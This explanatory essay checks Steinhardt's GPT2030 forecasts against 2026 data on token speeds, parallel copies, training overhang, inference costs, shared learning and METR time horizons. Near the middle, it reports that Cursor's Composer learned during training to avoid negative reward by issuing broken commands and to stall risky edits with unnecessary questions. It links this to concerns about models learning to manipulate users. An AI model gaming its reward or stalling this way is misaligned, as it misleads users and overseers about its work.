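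The rule also leaves out latency, the fixed delay before data arrive, which doesn't shrink with the blocks. Steinhardt estimated that a multiplication on a cluster of A100s would take 4 to 5 microseconds, of which about 1.5 were latency. A model with 160 multiplications in a row would then need about 0.7 milliseconds per token. The forecast of 125 times human speed requires one token every 0.96 milliseconds, so it was physically reasonable. But a system already this fast couldn't become 25 times faster. If 3 of the 4.5 microseconds shrink by a factor of 25 and the 1.5 microseconds of latency stay the same, each multiplication becomes only 2.8 times faster.

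In practice, raising speed has reduced throughput much more than Steinhardt's rule predicts. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes a configuration where raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output per chip from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Under the rule, a tenfold speed-up should reduce throughput a little over threefold, but here it fell about thirtyfold. Part of the difference may be that the rule allows for spreading a model over ever more chips, such as the 576 that Steinhardt's scheme for GPT-3 would have used.

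An eight-chip server could in theory read the weights that the open model GLM-5 needs for each token about 3,000 times a second, but real systems are far slower. Shan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to latency. Real systems run the model as thousands of small programs, and starting and stopping each one takes time. A newer engine, TileRT, combines them into one program that runs continuously. It reached 494 tokens a second on such a server with a version of the model that uses more bytes per weight, but it can serve only one request at a time.

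### Serving speeds in 2026

In tokens, Steinhardt's median comes to about 42 a second, with a range of 4 to 167. The table shows where actual models fall.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5, April 2023 | 27 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 54 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | 84 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | up to 170 | up to 20 |
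| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 90 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 120 |

The standard speed for GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6 and Codex-Spark. At standard speed, leading models were already a little faster than Steinhardt's median for 2030. If the human rate is 13 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra would be 4.2 times as fast as a person, which is still close to 5.

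Some companies sell faster versions of their models at a higher price. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged up to six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports. By November the premium had shrunk. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for its coding tool lists $80 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the speed, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a standard price of $40. Under Steinhardt's rule, a 2.5-fold speedup would multiply the cost by $\sqrt{2.5}$, or about 1.6. GPT-6 Astra's fast version also costs double, and Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* shows it running at 84 tokens a second, about 1.6 times the standard speed. These prices include any profit the companies make, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of speed.

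The highest speeds come from specialised chips. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, which it can read at 21 petabytes a second, about 2,600 times the memory bandwidth of an NVIDIA B200 chip. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras hardware for a small group of customers at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Codex-Spark, a coding model that also runs on Cerebras chips, works at about 125 times human speed, which Steinhardt expected owners to reach by spreading a model over many chips.

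Steinhardt's figure of 5 has held up well, but his reason for not going higher has not. Further speed helps little when someone is reading the answer as it appears, but it helps a lot when a model writes thousands of words that nobody reads on the way to a result. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and it expects Ultrafast to let them fit several rounds into a working day.

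### From tokens to finished tasks

Reasoning models write a long hidden chain of text before they answer. At 54 tokens a second, a chain of 20,000 tokens takes about six minutes. A person who finds the answer in two minutes is therefore faster, even though the model generates text at 6.5 times the speed of human thinking.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need to finish a task. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took about 75. Both generate about 54 tokens a second at standard speed, so words per minute would not show the improvement. Astra seems to use few tokens in general, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used the fewest of any agent in its coding index. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* now ranks models by minutes per task as well as by tokens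 per second.

Cerebras ran its own speed test, according to tbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes and was about as accurate. Cerebras rates Sol's writing speed at 11 times that of Fable 5, but Sol finished the exam only 7 times as fast. Either Sol wrote more per question than Fable 5, or some of its time went into delays that faster writing doesn't shorten.

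One such delay is the wait for the first token, the $a$ in McKinney's formula. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for developers says fast mode mainly speeds up the text after that token. Agents that write software also have to wait for tests to run and pages to load. If writing takes 80% of the time on a task, a model that writes 14 times faster finishes the task only 3.9 times faster. Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, where nobody is waiting for each reply.

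One model took months to finish the video game Pokémon Red, which people usually complete in a few dozen hours. A later model finished the remake, FireRed, in about 50 hours. The games aren't identical and the models may have had different tools, but standard token speeds differ far less than this between recent models, so the later model probably took many fewer unnecessary steps.

METR, the evaluation group behind the developer trials, says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This fits Steinhardt's median surprisingly well, considering how loosely tokens correspond to work. But it leaves out the tasks where the agent fails. Suppose a person needs time $T$ for a task, an agent is $s$ times faster and succeeds with probability $p$, and the person redoes whatever the agent gets wrong. The average time is then

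$$\frac{T}{s}+(1-p)\,T$$

With an agent that is 5 times faster and succeeds half the time, this comes to $0.7\,T$, a saving of only 30%. Raising the agent's speed to 125 times human would cut the time to about $0.51\,T$, while raising its success rate to 90% at the original speed would cut it to $0.3\,T$. The formula leaves out the time needed to find out which attempts failed.

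## How many copies can run and how they learn together

How much work the copies of GPT2030 can do together depends on how many chips their owner has. Steinhardt estimated this from the compute used in training, because whoever trains a model needs many chips and still has them when training ends. The training overhang is the work the model could do if its owner spent as many FLOP running it as training it.

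### The training overhang line by line

Steinhardt started from GPT-3. At 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, its training compute of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP would generate about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. At the human rate of 500 tokens a minute, with 525,600 minutes in a year, this comes to

$$\frac{9\times10^{11}}{500\times525{,}600}\approx3{,}400\ \text{human-years}$$

There is a shorter way to get this number. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token and running the model takes about 2, so for a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of training data the overhang is

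$$\frac{6ND}{2N}=3D$$

Model size cancels out, so the overhang is three times the number of training tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which again gives an overhang of about 900 billion.

Steinhardt's projected 10²⁸ FLOP is about 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute. Under the square-root rule, the training data grow by a factor of $\sqrt{33{,}000}\approx180$, and the overhang grows in proportion, to 620,000 human-years. But GPT-3 was too large for its training data, so scaling up from it gives too low a figure. Steinhardt reckoned that OpenAI should have used the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size on four times the data, which raises the projection to 2.5 million human-years. With the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the data would increase by a factor of 3.4 instead of 4, and the projection would be about 2.1 million.

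He then adjusted for the supply of data. If good text ran out and nothing replaced it, the overhang would grow only 8-fold instead of 180-fold. Synthetic data would push the other way. When a model writes 32 solutions and learns from five of them, each training update costs as much as 8.4 passes through the model instead of the usual 3, and Steinhardt calculated that this could raise the growth to 300-fold. He settled on 100-fold as his central estimate and gave the result as 1.8 million human-years. The multiplication actually gives

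$$3{,}400\times4\times100=1.36\ \text{million}$$

He would have needed 132-fold growth to reach 1.8 million. That estimate is about a third higher than his own steps support, but the difference is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million.

Metaculus forecasters had also predicted that the largest model of 2030 would have 2.5 × 10¹⁵ weights. Combined with their compute forecast, that implies a smaller overhang than GPT-3's. Steinhardt disregarded this estimate because the largest model would probably not be the best one.

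The overhang is three times the training data, so a forecast of 1.8 million human-years implies that GPT2030's developer will train it on about 160 trillion tokens. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which gives an overhang of about 170,000 human-years. Steinhardt's guess for GPT-4 was 130,000. If datasets kept growing 2.7-fold a year, they would grow from 15 to 160 trillion tokens in about 2.4 years, but the leading developers don't publish the figures needed to check this.

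### From human-years to calendar time

These human-years count every hour of the day, so 1.8 million of them equal about 7.9 million working years of 2,000 hours each.

Steinhardt's figure of 2.4 months comes from running 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed:

$$\frac{1.8\ \text{million}}{1.8\ \text{million}\times5}=0.2\ \text{years}=2.4\ \text{months}$$

The division is right, but the owner needs enough chips to run that many fast copies at once. By definition, the overhang takes as many FLOP as training did. If the chips are equally efficient at both jobs, the training cluster would take as long to do the work as it took to train the model, however fast each copy runs. The work would take 2.4 months on that cluster only if training also took 2.4 months. In his estimate of parallel learning, Steinhardt allowed for a training run of up to 1.2 years. A cluster that took 1.2 years to train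 the model could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at 5 times human speed, and would take 1.2 years to do all 1.8 million human-years of work.

Steinhardt thought that an organisation with strong reasons might also get more chips and run ten times as many copies as its training cluster allowed, since GPT-4's training had used only about 0.01% of the world's computing power.

Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's 2023 update both implied that more copies could run than Steinhardt estimated, and Holden Karnofsky, following Cotra, put the number at 100 million copies running for a year each. Part of the difference is that Karnofsky assumed a larger training run, of 10³⁰ FLOP. By the square-root rule, a hundred times the compute would raise Steinhardt's figure tenfold to 18 million, still less than a fifth of Karnofsky's. Steinhardt guessed that his estimate differed from Cotra's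 and Davidson's mostly because of how he treated the shortage of text.

### Counting AI workers on real chips

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with the chips it already had. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips to run its models. Epoch used this figure and ChatGPT's message counts to estimate GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

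That many tokens is equivalent to the work of 80 million people, if each thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, and a person thinks only about 30,000 tokens in that time. Adjusting for this difference reduces the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the models can do at all.

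An older method divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain, often taken as 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. OpenAI's chips would then amount to only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch says this is 500 times fewer than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

Steinhardt's 1.8 million human-years equal about 470 trillion tokens, which OpenAI could generate in 25 days at 19 trillion a day. A single company had therefore passed the 2030 forecast by 2025, as measured in text, though with a much smaller model than Steinhardt had in mind. Epoch thinks GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, while a balanced model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP would use 30 to 180 times as much. It is less clear whether OpenAI could match the forecast in work done. If GPT-5 needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, OpenAI would need between 12 weeks and 2.3 years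 to complete 1.8 million human-years of it.

Far fewer copies can run at once when they work on long documents or long tasks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast NVIDIA's newest chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could run an open model called Kimi K2.6. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens. Even the lower figure equals the thinking of about 60 million people working around the clock. Long requests are slower because, although conversations in a batch share the model's weights, each has its own stored context, which the chip has to reread for every new token. That context is large for an agent working through a large codebase.

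Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year as chips become more numerous and improve in quality. Li's later *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found faster growth for agents. It used an index that accounts for memory as well as arithmetic, and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a more direct test from June 2026, which replays recorded sessions of coding agents and measures how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt.

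The highest counts are for the end of 2027. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the memory chips that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 to 2027, since memory limits how many AI chips can be built. They then estimate how many agents the resulting hardware could run, counting each continuously running session as one agent. The table compares these estimates with Steinhardt's, with his human-years converted into 2,000-hour working years.

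| Estimate | Hardware | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, if training takes 1.2 years | One developer's training cluster, 2030 | 7 million |
| Steinhardt, if training takes 2.4 months | One developer's training cluster, 2030 | 39 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million |
| Li and Bye, best models | World production, 2025 to 2027 | 140 to 700 million |
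| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | World production, 2025 to 2027 | 8 billion |

The rows measure slightly different things. Steinhardt counted words, Epoch adjusted for the number of tokens a task needs, and Li and Bye counted hours without adjusting for the speed or quality of the work. The last two rows also cover all developers combined. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20 to 30% of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI.

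Developers use all of these chips for research, training and serving paying customers, and by some measures demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as capacity. Li and Bye worry, however, that there may be more agents than customers will pay for. If only a fifth of the new hardware served customers at today's prices, it would have to bring in $2.6 to 5.3 trillion a year, while the revenue trend points to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

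It is also unclear how much a million copies can do that a thousand can't. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability. Some work can be split entirely among copies, like the 4,000 separate mathematics problems that OpenAI gave its model. But if 5% of a project has to be done in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times faster than one copy.

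### The falling cost of a given ability

The number of copies a fixed budget can pay for depends on price, which has fallen quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year ($0.53^4\approx0.08$).

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the summary of that study (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an example from GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, scoring 75% with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles.

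The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the decline comes from shrinking profit and doesn't let anyone run more copies on the same chips. One of their readers pointed out that AI companies also sell at a loss, which would make the technology look cheaper than it is.

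Other methods find much smaller price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half ($e^{0.73}\approx2.1$). This estimate is far from exact, since leaving out benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data changes the rate by 0.49. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

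*The Price of Progress* (2025) describes a similar spread in earlier work. One group found that token prices at a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Another found that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a selection of MATH problems, but only 3.2 on the harder AIME.

Much of the disagreement disappears when prices are compared for a fixed task. Answers as good as last year's are now available for a small fraction of last year's price, but most buyers want better answers and pay for a newer model that runs for longer on each one. The 13-fold figure is therefore useful for estimating how many copies of an old model a budget will cover, but it is a poor guide for GPT2030, which would be one of the best models of its time.

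### How copies learn together

Steinhardt credits his argument about shared learning to Geoffrey Hinton. Copies of a model have identical weights, so whatever one copy learns can go directly into all the others. Each copy works on different examples and calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in every weight would affect the error. A central computer averages the gradients and sends the same correction to every copy:

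$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$, $\eta$ sets the step size, and the batch size $B$ is the number of examples in the average. After this update the copies are identical again, and each has also learned from the examples that other copies processed.

One example gives only a rough idea of which way to change the weights. Averaging cancels the noise, but once most of it has gone, further examples add little. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off in 2018. If $S$ is the number of steps and $E$ the number of examples needed to reach a given performance, then approximately

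$$S=S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right),\qquad E=E_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

At the critical batch size $B_{\text{crit}}$, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. At ten times that size, it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum number of examples, so most of the extra copies' work is wasted. Steinhardt expected little waste because developers already used batches in the millions.

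How well the copies can learn together depends on how often the weights change. A million copies at human speed generate 8.3 million tokens a second, so the system would have to update about once a second to keep each batch in the low millions of tokens. If it updates every five hours instead, 150 billion tokens accumulate between updates. The developer can divide these into smaller batches and take many training steps in a row, but the model then learns from text generated by an older version of itself, which is less useful in reinforcement learning.

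Steinhardt based his figure for learning on the number of copies. A million copies that each learn for a day together get a million days of experience, or 2,740 years, which he rounded down to 2,500. He left out the fivefold speed-up.

He had two reasons to expect at least a million copies. First, the training cluster could run 1.5 million, as above. Second, he estimated that ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023 had asked for about 50,000 person-days of text each day, so twenty times as much use would give a million person-days. ChatGPT was well past that mark by September 2025, when it was sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, the average Epoch AI assumed, that is 22 million person-days of text each day.

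### Whether deployed models learn from their users

Few of those conversations change the model while people are using it. As far as outsiders can tell, the weights of the leading general models stay fixed between versions, and what users write can affect them only if the developer includes it in later training. If a user corrects one copy on Monday, the correction does not carry over to the copy someone else uses on Tuesday.

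Most shared learning happens before release, when developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers. Many copies of a model attempt tasks at the same time, and developers use their combined results to update it. The amount of practice is already on the scale Steinhardt described, since DeepSeek's R1 generated trillions of tokens and each trillion is about 3,800 human-years. The company behind the code editor Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, in isolated copies of a programmer's working environment, which the company could reset after each attempt. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Composer learned to write and run its own tests during this training without being taught to.

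Cursor goes further and trains models on how its users respond to them. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect the data for the next training step, which it called fast for the industry. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

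In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, with a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor prefers real users to simulated ones because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer. According to daily.dev's summary, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%.

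Cursor's process is close to the mechanism Steinhardt described, on a smaller scale. Cursor says only that the process uses "billions of tokens". If each version used 5 billion, that would be 19 human-years of experience per version, or about 90 human-years a day, compared with Steinhardt's 2,500. The gains are also modest for that much experience. A user's reaction gives little information about what exactly the model did right or wrong, so the model may learn little from a large amount of text.

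Composer also learned behaviours that Cursor didn't want. On tasks it was likely to do badly at, it could avoid a negative reward by issuing a broken command, and it sometimes put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Steinhardt had worried that a model with millions of users could practise manipulating them. Composer's behaviours were much milder, but they came from the same kind of training, and because the copies share weights, every copy would acquire any such habit at the next update.

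## Working without supervision and speeding up AI research

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to run for several human-equivalent days before somebody had to reset or steer it, though he had no trend to support this figure. Its copies could do more than a million years of work in total, but only in pieces a few days long. He thought they couldn't simply replace human researchers because their skills would be uneven, experiments would take time and money, and each copy could work alone for only a limited time.

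Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected in a comment on the post. He predicted that a model able to work reliably for a day on many kinds of task would very quickly progress to tasks lasting weeks, months and years, because what it learned on short tasks would carry over to long ones. Another reader replied that the obstacle might be a need for regular guidance rather than a lack of ability. A human employee could also work for weeks without talking to the manager, but after a few days the employee's idea of what the manager wants would be out of date.

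Kokotajlo also objected to the date. He argued that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, its predecessor in 2027 should already speed it up a good deal, so developers would reach GPT2030's abilities before 2030.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has the best-known data on the first objection. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

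METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Then it runs each model six times on every task. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and a program checks the results. The easiest take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one that takes about eight hours, in which a programmer must speed up a tool for testing trading strategies without breaking any of its functions.

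METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how good the model is, and $\beta$ sets how fast its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when $p$ is one half, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Suppose each doubling in task length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours then has even odds on 40-hour tasks, odds of 2 to 1 on 20-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on 10-hour tasks. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 10 hours.

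The table shows how much the 50% horizon has grown. The last figure is from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
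| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these time horizons measure how difficult a task is, although people often misread them as the time a model can run without supervision. A model that works five times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. An agent that spends a week on simple, repetitive work doesn't have a week-long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

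A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, some of which a model completes much more reliably than others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had an even chance of success.

METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who wrote the code. METR thinks these times probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

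Forty hours is five working days, or 1.7 days around the clock. Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to handle tasks equivalent to several days of human work. The best models of late 2026 had roughly reached that level on well-specified software tasks, with a 50% chance of success.

Kokotajlo's prediction of a sudden rise after that is harder to judge. The measured horizon passed a working day in early 2026 and had roughly tripled by November, which looks like ordinary exponential growth. But his prediction was about a model that works reliably on many kinds of task, and succeeding half the time on software tasks doesn't meet that condition.

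### Extending the trend to 2030

METR first found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with a larger set of tasks, gives a shorter doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024. Faisal reports that the November update gives 3.6 months.

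If the horizon is 40 hours in December 2026 and doubles every $d$ months, then in December 2030 it will be

$$40\times2^{48/d}\ \text{hours}$$

The table converts the results into working years of 2,000 hours.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 2.3 working years |
| Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold | 46 working years |
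| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 200 working years |
| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 2.9 months | 17-fold | about 1,800 working years |

Rounding METR's exact figure for the longest period, 196 days (about 6.4 months), up to 7 months lowers the result from 3.5 working years to 2.3.

The starting point matters much less. If METR's horizons were ten times too long, the models would be 3.3 doublings behind where they seem to be. Each milestone would then come 23 months later on the slowest trend, and 12 months later if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But the forecast for a fixed date varies by a factor of nearly 800 across the table.

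The doubling times of the two middle trends differ by three weeks, but after four years the faster trend gives a horizon more than four times as long. Forecasts over shorter periods vary less. The horizon would reach one working year in August 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in the spring of 2030 if it doubles every 7 months.

It's also unclear what a horizon of 200 working years would mean. By METR's definition, the task would have to take one expert 200 working years and be impossible to split among several people. Hardly any work is like that, and nobody could time it. The fast trends would exceed anything METR could measure long before 2030, so they are better read as a forecast that the measure will stop being usable.

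Over the past year, horizons have grown faster than the slowest trend. In April 2026 Lee calculated that a doubling every six or seven months would bring a week-long horizon in 2027, and METR reported one that November. Cotra had allowed for somewhat faster growth. In January she predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March she had joined METR and considered her software forecasts much too conservative, as she writes in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

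### How solid the measurements are

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from changing the test. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set better overall, and the new rate was within the old one's margin of error.

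Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the other 26. Timing people is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to spend weeks on a single task.

When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, they also cannot establish the upper limit of its ability. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR (2026) then corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.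 The November set includes longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are again estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats each time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or a guess, and leaves out people who tried and failed. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28 to 47% when failed attempts were counted. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

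This makes sense, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope, while an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that every doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. They replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve $f(\log_2 t)$, which they fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. This means that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model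 than one that takes 3 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted success better than METR's straight line on tasks left out of the fitting. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the estimates for recent models changed less. They also estimated each model's overall ability from its results on all tasks, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where the hours and minutes on its axis are misleading.

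Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but they warn about extending it, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than about 30 hours. If the difficulty curve flattens again, horizons will shoot up without much gain in ability, and if it steepens, progress will seem to stall. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion after finding that four reasonable growth models fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

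According to Nguyen and Fithian, Steinhardt has compared METR's plot to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They point out that instruments measure carbon dioxide directly, whereas a time horizon is an estimate that depends on the choice of tasks.

### Work without a quick check

METR's tasks, like other benchmark tasks, are tidier than real jobs, where colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's earlier follow-up work found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In other fields, how long a task takes people can also be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite one study that found little connection between the two on video-understanding tasks, and another that found little across a broad range of paid work.

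In the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. One was to design a new evaluation of AI systems that METR's researchers would want to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Another task was grading philosophical arguments, which models did worse than people.

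There are signs of progress on the first task, designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This is slightly hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being good enough to use. METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend, and two ratings a year apart aren't enough to predict when a model will design evaluations as well as METR's researchers do.

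This gap fits developers' reliance on problems with checkable answers, since nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. It found no clear acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

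AI companies' own records suggest that horizons are far shorter in everyday work. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the kind METR uses. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with projections from METR's plot. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for the horizon at an 80% success rate were an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The projections were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

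Not all of that gap reflects a lack of ability. An employee who knows the company's code finishes a job much faster than METR's contractors would, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside the company. The 80% horizon is also one of METR's less dependable numbers. METR's curve has too few parameters to fit the top and the bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR 2026). According to the analysis of the four growth models, METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If they are too long, that would explain a good part of Naam's gap, but correcting them by that much would still leave the projections three or four times too high.

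Steinhardt's guess that models would run machine-learning experiments while scientists chose the direction has held up well so far. In late 2026, models could do week-long, well-specified programming tasks, but METR's staff wouldn't use the evaluations the models designed.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

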